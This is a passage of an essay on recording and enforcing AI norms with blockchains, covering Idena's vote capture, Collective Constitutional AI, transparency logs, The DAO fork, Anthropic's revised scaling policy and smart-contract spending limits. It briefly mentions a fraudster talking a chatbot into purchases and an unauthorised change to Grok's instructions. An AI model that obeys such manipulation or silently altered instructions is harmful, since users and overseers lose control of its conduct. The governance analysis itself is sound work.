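Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, shows what can happen when proof of personhood works as intended. Its founders wanted each person to have one vote and an equal claim to rewards. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied the network up to May 2022. They describe a failure, even though Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman holds its tokens, which gave both of them reasons to present it favourably.

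To join, people had to solve puzzles at the same time as everyone else. Each puzzle contained photographs that told a story in one order but made no sense in another. Participants had two minutes to solve six puzzles, and they had to repeat the test every one to three weeks. An account became "verified" and gained a vote after two successful sessions, and became "human" after four. Because everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could complete it for more than one account. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotal evidence that a few unusually quick people could manage two accounts, or very rarely three.

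Idena also made it risky to buy an account. It locked up 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit, and withdrawing the deposit destroyed the account's status. A seller who had kept a copy of the private key could withdraw the deposit after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing. The buyer would also have to find someone to pass the test every few weeks.

These defences largely worked, and bots failed to create fake accounts during the period. However, it ended before today's AI models existed, and Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that newer models might be able to solve the puzzles. Organisers, whom the study calls "puppeteers", got around the defences by having real people take the tests, obtaining their private keys and controlling their accounts, at best paying them for it. The rewards that made this worthwhile were only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every one to three weeks.

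By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the separate entities on the network, controlled at least 40% of the accounts and received about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts and received 24% of the rewards. Some groups of accounts were genuinely cooperative, but puppeteers controlled most of the groups. The network would have looked like thousands of equal individuals to someone reading the ledger.

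These figures are shares of accounts, so they do not show how a vote on an AI norm would have gone. The newest accounts had no vote, and the 23 entities were not a single coalition. But a coalition that controlled 40% of the votes would need only about one in six of the remaining votes to reach a majority.

Ohlhaver and colleagues distinguish between keeping out bots and keeping out people who act like bots because somebody else controls them. Idena managed the first. They argue that the second requires preventing collusion, which no test of a person's body or intelligence can do. The problem may be larger or smaller in other systems. Idena paid everyone who passed its tests, which gave puppeteers a steady income to collect, and a vote that paid nothing would attract fewer of them. But a company facing a costly restriction on its AI products might pay far more than $14 for a vote.

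Secret ballots would discourage vote-buying less than they do in ordinary elections, because someone who has another person's private key can cast that person's vote directly. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that preventing people from buying votes on-chain may encourage them to do it off-chain, where it can be cheaper. Secret ballots could also make controlled accounts harder to find, because auditors would no longer see which accounts always voted together.

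### A simulated defence against coordinated voters

A minority can win a vote if its opponents are divided. Suppose 70 honest members of the group split their votes among four acceptable wordings of the chatbot rule, with 20, 18, 17 and 15 votes. The other 30 all support a fifth wording, which lets the company hide the disclosure where nobody will read it. If the wording with the most votes wins, the group adopts the fifth, although 70% of its members oppose it.

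In *Society Protect*, Neulinger, Sparer and colleagues (2024) propose a blockchain with an anonymous voting mechanism for AI alignment rules and simulate the outcomes of votes. In their scenario, most voters are trustworthy and don't coordinate, while a smaller number of malicious agents all choose the same option. They conclude that the mechanism lets the majority settle on a legitimate option and outvote the malicious one. This also depends on people making well-considered choices, an assumption they justify with social identity theory, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to.

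No real people voted on AI rules in this study. A simulation can test whether a mechanism works when voters behave as its designers expect, but not whether real voters would behave that way. Neulinger and colleagues claim only that the results support "well-founded assumptions" about the system's robustness.

The scenario also assumes that malicious agents are in the minority, so it depends on proof of personhood. Without a limit on false accounts, an attacker could create a majority and defeat even perfectly coordinated honest voters. Idena shows that hidden controllers can also build up a large share of the votes through real people. If a coalition put 40% of the votes behind one option, more than two-thirds of the remaining voters would have to agree on the same alternative to beat it, compared with less than a quarter if the coalition had 19%.

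Ordinary elections have simpler ways to deal with split majorities. A second round between the two most popular wordings would let the 70 honest members unite behind the one that received 20 votes. Ranked ballots can do something similar in one round. The group could use either method with or without a ledger, so a test of *Society Protect*'s mechanism would ideally compare it with both.

### Asking the public

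In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, did not use a blockchain. Participants voted on short statements on an online platform called Polis and could add their own. Anthropic turned the results into a list of principles, called a constitution, and used it to train a model, though a model may not follow a constitution just because the public wrote it.

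The organisers chose a sample of people instead of opening the vote to anyone with an account. This makes false identities much less of a problem, because an attacker can't join simply by registering. It also lets the organisers estimate what everyone else thinks. If 60% of a truly random sample of 1,000 people support a statement, support in the whole population is probably within about three percentage points of that. An open vote doesn't allow such an estimate, even with a million participants, because the people who vote may differ from those who don't. Real samples are never perfectly random, and the quality of this one would depend on how the organisers recruited people. Recording the recruitment on a ledger wouldn't improve the sample.

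Polis also groups participants who vote alike and looks for statements with support across the groups, rather than just a simple majority overall. Suppose that one group has 70 people and another has 30. One statement has the support of 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller, or 66% overall. A second has the support of 65% of each group. The first gets slightly more votes, but the second better reflects agreement between the groups. One way to capture this is to multiply the groups' levels of support, which gives 0.09 for the first statement and about 0.42 for the second.

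Ohlhaver and colleagues reach a similar view from their study of Idena. They argue that one vote per person is not enough for democratic governance, because people with the same interests and biases can form a bloc without conspiring. A good system would account for such clusters and look for public goods that benefit people across them. This requires some information about how voters are related or how they usually vote, which is hard to reconcile with complete anonymity.

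A ledger could have given Collective Constitutional AI a fixed record of its process. The organisers could have anchored the list of statements, the anonymised votes, the code that grouped the participants and the final constitution. Outsiders with copies of the files could then have repeated the calculation and confirmed that nobody had changed the data since. They would still have had to judge whether the constitution was a fair reading of the votes, because somebody has to decide which statements to combine and how to turn popular statements into instructions for a model, and both decisions can change what the statements mean.

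Inclusive.AI came closer to the proposals for ledger voting because it borrowed its voting methods from DAOs. OpenAI funded the project through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. A ledger would have been most useful to participants who suspected the organisers of miscounting, because they could have checked the total themselves. But the organisers would still have chosen the questions and decided who could take part, and OpenAI could still have ignored the answers.

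Both exercises raise the question of whether one vote should settle the rules for everyone. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of a single institution or moral authority. They include public constitutions among these, but want individuals and communities to be able to choose what an AI system should help them pursue. On this view, the 60 members who want the chatbot rule and the 40 who don't might be better served by two chatbots than by a more accurate count. Separate chatbots would work for matters of taste, such as formality, but less well for the disclosure rule. That rule is partly meant to protect people who never chose the chatbot, such as a customer who phones a company and hears a convincing human voice.

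## What does a blockchain protect that a signed public log does not?

Once a group agrees on its wording, it needs a record that nobody can change unnoticed. A blockchain can provide one, but a signed file, a public version history or a tamper-evident log on an ordinary server can provide much of the same protection for less money. Whether a blockchain is worth the extra cost depends mostly on who might want to alter the record.

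### What immutability guarantees

Immutability means that nobody can alter or remove a past entry without others noticing. A blockchain guarantees this only if honest participants (those who follow the ledger's rules) control enough of the network. The share they need depends on the consensus mechanism.

Under proof of work, an attacker who rebuilds the chain from an old block has to overtake the honest nodes, which keep adding new blocks in the meantime. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous designer, worked out the odds in 2008. If the attacker has a share q of the computing power and the honest nodes have the rest, p, then the probability of ever catching up from z blocks behind is

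(q/p)^z if q is smaller than p, and 1 otherwise.

An attacker who has 10% of the computing power and is six blocks behind has about a two-in-a-million chance of catching up. With 30% of the power the chance is about 0.6%, and with 45% it is about 30%. An attacker with 50% or more is certain to catch up eventually.

Suppose the 100 members anchored their chatbot rule on Bitcoin a year ago. About 52,600 blocks now lie on top of it, so an attacker with a minority of the computing power has practically no chance of replacing the record. An attacker with 60% would start a year of the whole network's work behind and gain on the honest nodes at only a fifth of the network's total rate. Catching up would take about five years if the total computing power stayed the same.

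Rebuilding blocks takes very little computing power on a proof-of-stake ledger, so designers have to make cheating expensive in another way. On Ethereum, for example, the network confiscates part of a node's deposit if the node signs two competing blocks, a penalty called slashing.

A permissioned ledger, which is run by a few selected members, gives a weaker guarantee. Many such ledgers work correctly as long as fewer than a third of the members misbehave, so a ledger with seven members can tolerate two. Five of the seven could replace the group's entry using only their own signatures. The other two could object and produce their copies of the original. But if all seven agreed, and nobody outside had kept a copy, the change would leave no trace.

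### What a permanent entry leaves open

A preserved entry can still be wrong. For example, if a member accidentally anchored a draft of the chatbot rule, the draft would have a permanent record.

A company could also anchor hashes of five versions of a chatbot rule in January, using accounts that nobody connects with it, and publish only the most convenient version in June. Anyone who checked would find that this text had existed in January, but they would have no reason to suspect that the other four existed, because a hash reveals practically nothing about its text. Announcing in advance which account or smart contract will hold the official norm can prevent this. Readers would still have to learn the right address from outside the ledger, and they would not know whether the chatbot had ever received the text.

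### The price of a full text and of a hash

Storing the whole norm on-chain would remove the risk of losing the text, but it is expensive. Ethereum measures computing costs in units called gas, and its smart contracts keep data in slots of 32 bytes. The long-standing charge for filling an empty slot is 20,000 gas. A document of 180,000 bytes, or roughly 30,000 English words, therefore needs

180,000 ÷ 32 = 5,625 slots, and 5,625 × 20,000 = 112.5 million gas.

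Storing a 32-byte hash takes one slot and 20,000 gas. Every transaction also has a fixed charge of 21,000 gas, which raises the total for the hash to 41,000. With that charge included, the document needs about 2,700 times as much gas as the hash, instead of 5,625 times. An Ethereum block could hold 60 million gas at the end of 2025, so the document would have filled nearly two blocks.

Users pay for gas in ether, Ethereum's currency, at a price that moves with demand. If a unit of gas cost a billionth of an ether and an ether cost $3,000, the document would cost about $340 to store and the hash about 12 cents. Both costs rise in proportion to the gas price. These prices are illustrations, and Ethereum's developers also revise the gas charges and the block limit, so a group would need to check the current figures before choosing. Storing the document is still likely to cost thousands of times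 as much as storing the hash.

The group could store a short rule in full instead of only its hash. "The assistant must tell users that it is an AI" has 46 characters and fits into two slots, so storing it would take only 20,000 gas more than storing its hash. Developers can also put a longer text in a transaction's data instead of a contract's storage. This costs much less, but smart contracts can't read the text later.

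Most groups would probably anchor only the hash of a long document and leave someone to keep and publish the text. If the company is the only keeper, it can't change the text undetected, but it can take it down. People would then know that a norm had existed by a certain date but couldn't find out what it was. This worry is realistic, since *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that existing platforms for tracking how developers train AI models seem to keep much of the data off-chain, often where users can't reach it directly. The group can easily protect itself by giving copies to many people. Anyone can check a copy against the hash, so one surviving copy is enough, even if its owner isn't trustworthy.

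### Signatures, version histories and transparency logs

The simplest alternative to a ledger is a signed document. The company or the members sign the file with their private keys, and any later change makes the signatures invalid. But signers can put whatever date they like on a file, and a company could sign a version that says "must" for regulators and another that says "may" for customers. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* that a stolen key casts doubt on everything signed with it, even before the theft. A dated public record could show that a document already existed when the thief got the key.

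Software developers often publish a version history using a system such as Git, in which each saved version contains the hash of the one before. The hashes link the versions much like the blocks of a blockchain, but these systems have no consensus mechanism. The project's owner can replace the public history with a new one, and only people who kept the old one will notice. The website that hosts the project can also remove it. Ishmaev mentions GitHub's control over who can share software and PayPal's control over who can send money as examples of the power trusted parties hold.

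A transparency log solves more of these problems. One operator runs it, but outsiders can verify that the operator only ever adds entries. The best-known example is Google's Certificate Transparency. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate from a company, called a certificate authority, that vouches for the site's identity. An attacker with a false certificate could impersonate the bank. *Monitoring Auditable Claims in the Cloud* (2023) describes how Certificate Transparency records the certificates that publicly trusted authorities issue, so that people can find the false ones. Other projects use the same idea to detect malicious firmware and software updates. Their problem is close to the group's, since everyone who downloads an update should get the same file.

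The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. If it has eight entries, the operator's software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four new hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root. A change to any entry would change the root. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, and this signed statement is called the tree head.

To prove that the chatbot rule is entry 3, the operator can send three hashes instead of the whole log: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. A reader hashes the rule, combines the result with these three hashes and checks that the outcome matches the signed root. In a log with about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough, or 640 bytes. The operator can use a similarly short list to prove that a newer tree only adds entries to an older one. *Auditable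 data structures* (2023) lists both checks among the queries that a verifiable log supports.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, one with the "must" version for the regulator and one with the "may" version for customers. Each would pass all these checks. To catch this, people compare the tree heads they have received, a practice called gossip. If the regulator and a customer both hold heads for 1,000 entries and the roots differ, the operator has signed two histories of the same length, and anyone can verify the signatures. If the customer's head covers 1,200 entries instead, they can ask for proof that the larger tree extends the smaller one, which the operator can't provide. The operator also can't repair the split later because, as Hicks and colleagues explain, no later tree can be proven to extend both trees once they differ. To avoid detection, the operator would have to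 keep the two audiences from comparing tree heads for as long as the log existed.

Gossip detects a split only after it has happened, and only if people on both sides compare their tree heads. The honest majority on a blockchain would settle on one history from the start. The group could get closer to this by appointing three witnesses, perhaps a university, a newspaper and a consumer organisation, who sign a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. Readers would reject any head signed by fewer than two witnesses. Any two pairs of witnesses share a member, so the operator could not get two conflicting histories approved unless at least one witness cheated.

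Hicks and colleagues built the same audit system on a permissioned blockchain, Hyperledger Fabric, and on Trillian, open-source software that generalises Certificate Transparency, so the two can be compared unusually directly. The system records requests for personal data, such as police requests for phone records, so that auditors and the people concerned can check them. Hicks and colleagues argue that either version would let people detect a tampered record. Fabric uses an ordering service to establish a single sequence of entries, while Trillian needs no consensus and relies on gossip, in which participants compare the versions of the log they have seen. Both versions work only if the party requesting the data and the party supplying it don't collude, because they could otherwise exchange the data without recording it.

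### DeepMind's hospital data audit

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, planned a log of this kind for its health division. The division processed patient data for British hospitals, mainly for Streams, an app that showed doctors and nurses test results and alerted them to possible kidney injury. Suleyman and Laurie (2017), in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*, announced that the division would record each use of the data and the reason for it. An entry might show that the system had checked a blood test against the National Health Service's algorithm for detecting kidney injury. Hospital staff would be able to search the log in real time and set alarms for unusual activity.

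Suleyman and Laurie's plan used Trillian and a Merkle tree, without a consensus network. As on a blockchain, nobody would be able to erase entries, and third parties could check for tampering. They reasoned that the health service already had trusted institutions, such as hospitals and national bodies, to verify the record, so it could avoid the energy use of most blockchains. They were more worried about "blind spots", since the audit would fail if any software could use the data without making an entry. They planned to rule this out with formal methods and expert audits of the code and data centres, which a blockchain would also have needed.

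DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), a reply to the division's panel of outside reviewers, promised the first steps for later that year, including a log of all access to stored patient data by people and machines. *DeepMind Health*, the design studio IF's account of its work for the division, describes prototypes of the audit, none of which used real patient records. The studio found that the complete log would overwhelm patients, so it designed a version that gave more detail on request. The prototype that went into production was for a device that checked the identity of hospital staff, not for the audit.

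In June 2018, King wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the division was "continuing to build" the audit. DeepMind does not appear to have announced a launch. That November it transferred the division to Google, which also ended the review panel, Research Professional News reported. Google later told Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust that it planned to shut Streams down, and the hospital group stopped using the app at the end of July 2021, according to the group's *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*. Olsen reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that one hospital trust, the Royal Free in London, would keep the app for the near future.

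There is no sign that the lack of a consensus mechanism hindered the project. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) identified a more serious weakness when it urged the division to find ways of making its public commitments reliable even if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise. Five months later, the division was moving to Google and the panel was closing. Anchoring the commitments on a blockchain would not have bound Google to them.

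### When nobody accepts a common operator

The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that blockchains are useful for much. In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology* (2019), he writes that he has looked at many applications and that all of them could have been just as secure without a blockchain. He argues that blockchains still require trust but move some of it from people and institutions to cryptography, software and networks, which are often single points of failure and offer no recourse when they fail. For example, a university archivist can correct a misfiled document, but if a group loses the only key to its smart contract, nobody may be able to restore its access.

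Schneier also thinks tampering with audit data is probably not an organisation's main security risk. This is a strong objection to recording AI norms on a blockchain, because a company can evade the chatbot rule without touching the record. In *Blockchain and Trust*, a version of the essay on his website, he dismisses permissioned ledgers as "blockchains in name only". These ledgers are shared append-only records with a list of authorised writers, and computer scientists knew how to build them long before Bitcoin.

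*Monitoring Auditable Claims in the Cloud* makes the more practical objection that blockchains are complex to deploy and need considerable resources. It describes one earlier blockchain-based monitoring system as suitable only for long-running tasks, such as those in logistics or manufacturing. Speed matters less for norms, which might change only a few times a year.

Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais turned similar doubts into a decision procedure in *Do You Need a Blockchain?* (2018). They recommend a blockchain only if several parties have to write to a shared record, do not all trust one another, and cannot use a trusted third party that is always online. They suggest a permissionless ledger if the writers are unknown, but a permissioned one is enough if the writers are known. A permissioned ledger can be public or private, depending on whether outsiders need to verify it.

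Under this procedure, a company that publishes its own rules for its chatbot doesn't need a blockchain, because it is the only writer. The 100 members might all want to write to the record, but could probably agree on a university or regulator to keep it. The remaining candidates for a blockchain are rivals, such as AI companies or states, that cannot agree on a neutral record-keeper.

Even rivals can often manage without a blockchain. If they sign a fixed text, each can keep a copy with everyone's signatures. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 named the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union as its depositaries. Rival AI companies could similarly each run a transparency log and sign one another's tree heads.

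A shared ledger becomes more useful when the record changes often and the order of entries matters. Suppose five companies keep a common list of forbidden uses, any three of them can amend it, and two conflicting amendments arrive on the same afternoon. Five separate logs might record the amendments in different orders, so the companies would need a procedure for deciding which came first. That procedure would be a consensus mechanism, so the companies would in effect have built a permissioned ledger.

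A public blockchain also has an advantage over a log when somebody powerful wants to suppress the record. A log's operator can refuse an entry or shut the log down, perhaps on a government's orders. Gossip can expose a rewritten log, but it can't keep a log running after the operator closes it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes resistance to censorship as the most distinctive aspect of blockchains' availability. It adds that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had repeated ones. Employees or citizens who wanted to record an AI norm against the wishes of their company or government would have a good reason to use a public blockchain.

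A permissioned ledger run by the five companies would not give them this protection, and it would also be a poor safeguard for the public. The companies have reasons to watch one another, but they may share an interest in weakening an expensive safety rule, and together they could replace the old entry. Outsiders would need their own copies of the record, or at least of its recent hashes. The companies could record the hash of their latest block on a public blockchain once a day, or print it in a few national newspapers.

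## What happens when a recorded norm has to change?

If nobody can change a recorded norm, its mistakes are permanent. The 100 members meet this problem as soon as a customer asks their chatbot to play a character in a story. Their norm "The assistant must tell users that it is an AI" makes no exception for fiction, and the members may want to add one. But anyone they authorize to replace the sentence could also weaken it.

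The group can easily record a corrected text by adding a new hash and leaving the old one in place. It is harder to settle which entry counts as the current norm and who decides that.

### A fixed address with replaceable code

Developers normally can't edit a smart contract's code once it is on the ledger. They get around this by dividing the work between two contracts. The first, called a proxy, has a permanent address and holds the data, in this case the hash of the current norm. It also holds the address of a second contract, which contains the rules for changing that hash. When someone calls the proxy, it runs the second contract's code on its own data. To change the rules, developers deploy a third contract and replace the second contract's address in the proxy with the new one. Users keep calling the same proxy. The old code stays on the blockchain, but the proxy no longer uses it.

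Suppose the second contract accepts a new hash only with the signatures of 51 members, and the group discovers that the contract sometimes counts a signature twice. A proxy lets them install a corrected version without sending everyone to a new address. But whoever holds the key to the proxy could also install a version that requires only their own signature, so the 51-signature rule is only as secure as that key. ERC-7777, a proposed Ethereum standard for robot rules, also lets rule sets be updated, which raises the same question of who controls the updates.

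The group could leave out the upgrade function. It would then have to fix the error by deploying a new contract and persuading everyone to use it, and some people would probably keep reading the old one.

### Who holds the key

A single administrator can correct a mistake within minutes, but anyone who steals the administrator's key can rewrite the norm just as quickly. Groups often divide this power among several signers. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and a 5% chance of being lost, and that what happens to one key doesn't affect the others:

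| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gains control | Chance that the group loses control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures makes theft extremely unlikely, but one lost key locks the group out. These figures are also based on keys that are more independent than real ones. In 2022, attackers took more than $500 million from Ronin, a service for moving assets between blockchains, after gaining control of five of its nine keys, four of them held by one company.

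A third option is a vote followed by a waiting period. The contract might publish an approved change and apply it seven days later, which gives people time to examine the new code and report problems. But the delay also applies to repairs. In 2021, an error in an approved upgrade caused the lending service Compound to give away tens of millions of dollars' worth of its own tokens, and its rules required about a week to make any correction. The group could reduce this problem by letting a few members immediately restore the previous version of the norm, but not write a new one.

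### The theft from The DAO

People can also override a ledger even when nobody holds a key to it. The DAO raised about $150 million in ether in spring 2016 to invest in new projects. Members could withdraw their share, but the contract sent the money before it reduced their balance. On 17 June, an attacker used a contract that requested another withdrawal whenever a payment arrived, so The DAO kept paying out on the same balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. The money went into an offshoot of The DAO, where a standard delay stopped the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks.

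Ethereum's developers used this time to write software that would move the ether into a refund contract. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July, splitting the blockchain into two versions, which engineers call a fork. The attacker's transactions are still recorded in both versions, but in the new one a special change to the balances cancelled their effect.

Supporters of the fork argued that investors had agreed to join an investment fund, and that a programming error shouldn't override what everyone had understood. They also worried about leaving more than 4% of all ether with a thief, because Ethereum was planning to move to proof of stake, which gives large holders more influence over the ledger. In their view, a blockchain exists because people choose to run its software, and those people may choose to change it.

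Opponents pointed out that The DAO's terms gave the code priority over any description of it, so the attacker had arguably followed the contract. If developers could reverse one unpopular transaction, governments might demand that they reverse others. The rescue also seemed unfair to people who had lost money in smaller failures and received no help.

The informal poll before the fork was weak evidence of agreement. About 87% of votes, weighted by ether held, supported the fork, but the voters held less than 6% of all ether. People's later behaviour is better evidence, since most users and businesses moved to the new version, although the original survived as Ethereum Classic.

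The case shows that immutability depends partly on people's willingness to leave the record alone. Thousands of strangers are unlikely to fork a public blockchain over one chatbot rule, so the group shouldn't expect a fork to help if it loses its key. If members of a permissioned ledger disagreed about a change and the ledger split, each version could contain a different "official" norm, and the company might follow the more convenient one.

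### When the meaning changes but the text doesn't

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, argues in her 2025 talk *Alignment is social* that static documents are a poor basis for alignment. She observes that human groups rely on shared judgements about what is acceptable, which people learn partly by watching what others punish. These judgements shift through argument, court decisions and everyday behaviour, so copying them once is not enough. Her example is mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic, when people's expectations changed quickly.

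Constitutions survive such changes because they use general terms like "due process". A society therefore also needs courts to decide what those terms require, with rules about evidence, who may speak and how judges resolve disagreements. For this reason, Hadfield thinks it makes little sense to give an AI system a constitution without an institution to interpret it.

She wants AI systems to have "normative competence", the ability to enter a community and work out what its members would accept. She compares a robot with a worker who earns a dollar for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot may knock it over, but the worker will walk around it. Although the contract never mentions vases, the worker can imagine how the employer and other people would react.

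Numbering the versions on a ledger partly addresses this argument. The ledger can show when a group replaced one text with another, and an AI system could check which version is current. But what people expect from a norm may change while its text, and therefore its hash, stays the same. If the norm is to tell users that they are talking to an AI, people might accept a small label at first, then demand a spoken warning after a wave of fraud with cloned voices.

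The group could appoint a panel to decide such cases and anchor each ruling, with its reasons, beside the version it interprets. This would be closer to what Hadfield has in mind. Her laboratory is experimenting with simulated communities that have an authoritative source, called an altar. The altar has authority only because all the agents know that the others consult it. A ledger could help by showing everyone the same rulings, but it couldn't make people consult them, and their quality would depend on the panel. Hadfield also said that an AI system would have to keep observing how people behave, and nobody is likely to record most of that on a ledger.

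Hadfield's argument leaves a role for fixed wording. She thinks successful groups balance adaptability with stability, because people need some confidence about what the rules will be tomorrow. If a company could reinterpret "tell" whenever it liked, the chatbot rule would soon mean very little. Hadfield also described her laboratory's experiments mostly as work in progress, so it is uncertain how well AI systems can learn normative competence.

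### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it lacked those measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment.

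In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises delays in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve.

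Semafor reported that a board member had contrasted the new flexibility with being tied to a mast. Advocates of recorded norms want something like the mast, a promise that holds even when it becomes hard to keep. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. But on balance, they prefer honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it was unlikely to keep.

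A ledger would not have prevented the change. Under the 2026 policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. An anchored hash of the old text does not affect this procedure. A smart contract could have blocked the registration of a new version without the signatures of, say, three outside experts, but Anthropic could still have published the new policy on its website and followed it. The company's conduct would then have contradicted the official register, which might have embarrassed the company. Giving outsiders a real veto would have required new legal arrangements, with or without a ledger.

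A ledger would also have revealed almost nothing new, because Anthropic published the revised policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. The company keeps a public list of versions, with marked-up comparisons for some, and the list had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Anchored hashes would be useful if the company later altered an old version, but many outsiders probably have copies already.

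People also disagreed about what the old pledge had meant. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. They therefore think the pledge was always conditional, while other readers had taken it to be binding. Both groups could read the same text, so a more secure copy would not have settled the argument.

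A compulsory waiting period might have made more difference. With 60 days' notice, employees, customers and regulators could have objected before the new policy took effect. A smart contract can impose such a delay on its own register, but a company can also promise to give notice without one.

### Silent changes to unpublished instructions

An anchored hash is more useful when outsiders cannot see the text. Many companies keep their chatbots' instructions private and can change them at any time. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and began publishing them. Users noticed because the answers were strange, but they would be much less likely to notice a change from "tell users that you are an AI" to "tell users if they ask".

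Suppose the company anchors a hash of its private instructions on 1 March and a hash of a new version on 10 May, each before the chatbot starts using that version. Outsiders can see that something changed in May, but not what. If a customer complains about an April conversation, a court or an auditor can ask for the April instructions and check them against the March hash. Without that hash, the company could write a more flattering version after the complaint and claim it had been in force all along. The hash doesn't prove that the chatbot used the text, and a transparency log could establish the date just as well.

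To keep its instructions secret, the company would have to add a long random number, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, if the March text leaked, someone could replace "must" with "may", hash the result and see whether it matched the May entry. The company would give the salt to the auditor along with the text.

### Votes, conduct records and the right to erasure

A norm rarely contains personal data, but a record of who voted for it usually does, and so do many logs of a chatbot's conversations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in many cases, have their data deleted. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities, explains in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version dated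 7 July 2026) how these rights apply to ledgers.

The guidelines make no exception for immutable records. The EDPB says organisations cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law, so they must plan for deletion before they build the system. If they don't, they might have to delete the whole blockchain to comply. Even an account address counts as personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) lists the view that immutability overrides GDPR obligations as one of the main misinterpretations it received.

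Correcting a record is sometimes easy. If a ledger wrongly records that a member voted against the norm, a later entry can cancel the false one. But the false entry remains visible, so this isn't enough where the member has a right to have it removed.

Hashing the votes doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the ledger holds a hash of "Member 37: yes". With 100 members and two possible votes, anyone can hash all 200 combinations and find the match. The EDPB considers hashes without a salt or secret key generally inadequate for personal data on a public blockchain. A salted hash is still personal data. But if the group deletes the vote and the salt, nobody should be able to link the remaining hash to Member 37, as long as the salt hasn't leaked and the hash function remains secure. Encryption is riskier on a permanent record, because advances in computing may eventually let someone read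 the data.

The EDPB generally advises keeping personal data off-chain. The 100 members could anchor the norm and the vote total, and keep the ballots in an ordinary database. If they wanted the ballots to be checkable, they could also anchor a salted hash of each one, then delete the ballots and salts once the period for challenging the result ended. After that, nobody could repeat the count. The group would therefore have to decide how long it could justify keeping a record of how people voted so that the vote could be checked.

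Similar limits apply to records of the chatbot's conduct. If a user asks the company to delete a conversation in which the chatbot broke the rule, the company may have to delete the best evidence of the violation. It could keep an anonymous summary, but an auditor would have to trust whoever wrote it. The guidelines also cover smart contracts that automatically make important decisions about people. Where the GDPR's rules on such decisions apply, the person must be able to contest the outcome and ask for human intervention, even after the contract has run.

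Somebody has to answer these requests, which is difficult if strangers around the world run the ledger. The EDPB therefore tells organisations to favour permissioned blockchains, where it is clearer who is responsible, and to consider whether they need a blockchain at all. This advice is a problem for a group that wants to keep its norm out of a company's control, because the members of a permissioned ledger, who can agree to delete a person's data, could also agree to replace the norm.

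## Which norms can a smart contract enforce?

An AI system can ignore a norm no matter how carefully people record and update it. Carlson and others therefore want smart contracts to enforce norms as well as store them. *Smart Contracts* (Eenmaa-Dimitrieva and Schmidt-Kessen, 2019) describes these programs as self-executing agreements and discusses them as a possible source of "no-party trust", where nobody has to rely on anyone else's good faith. A smart contract comes close to this for a few norms, but it controls only what passes through it, such as payments, permissions and registrations. It also needs an oracle to supply any fact that isn't on the ledger.

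### A spending limit

Suppose the company lets its chatbot buy data and computing time, and the 100 members want it to follow a second norm, "Spend no more than 100 dollars a day". The company puts the chatbot's budget into a smart contract, in a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar. The chatbot gets a key that lets it request payments but not withdraw money. When a request arrives, the contract checks the signature and the date and adds the amount to what the chatbot has already spent that day. It pays only if the total is 100 dollars or less.

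If the chatbot has spent 70 dollars and asks for 40 more, the contract rejects the request, whether the chatbot misunderstood the norm or a fraudster talked it into buying something. Researchers who study norms for software agents call this regimentation, which means making a violation impossible instead of punishing it afterwards.

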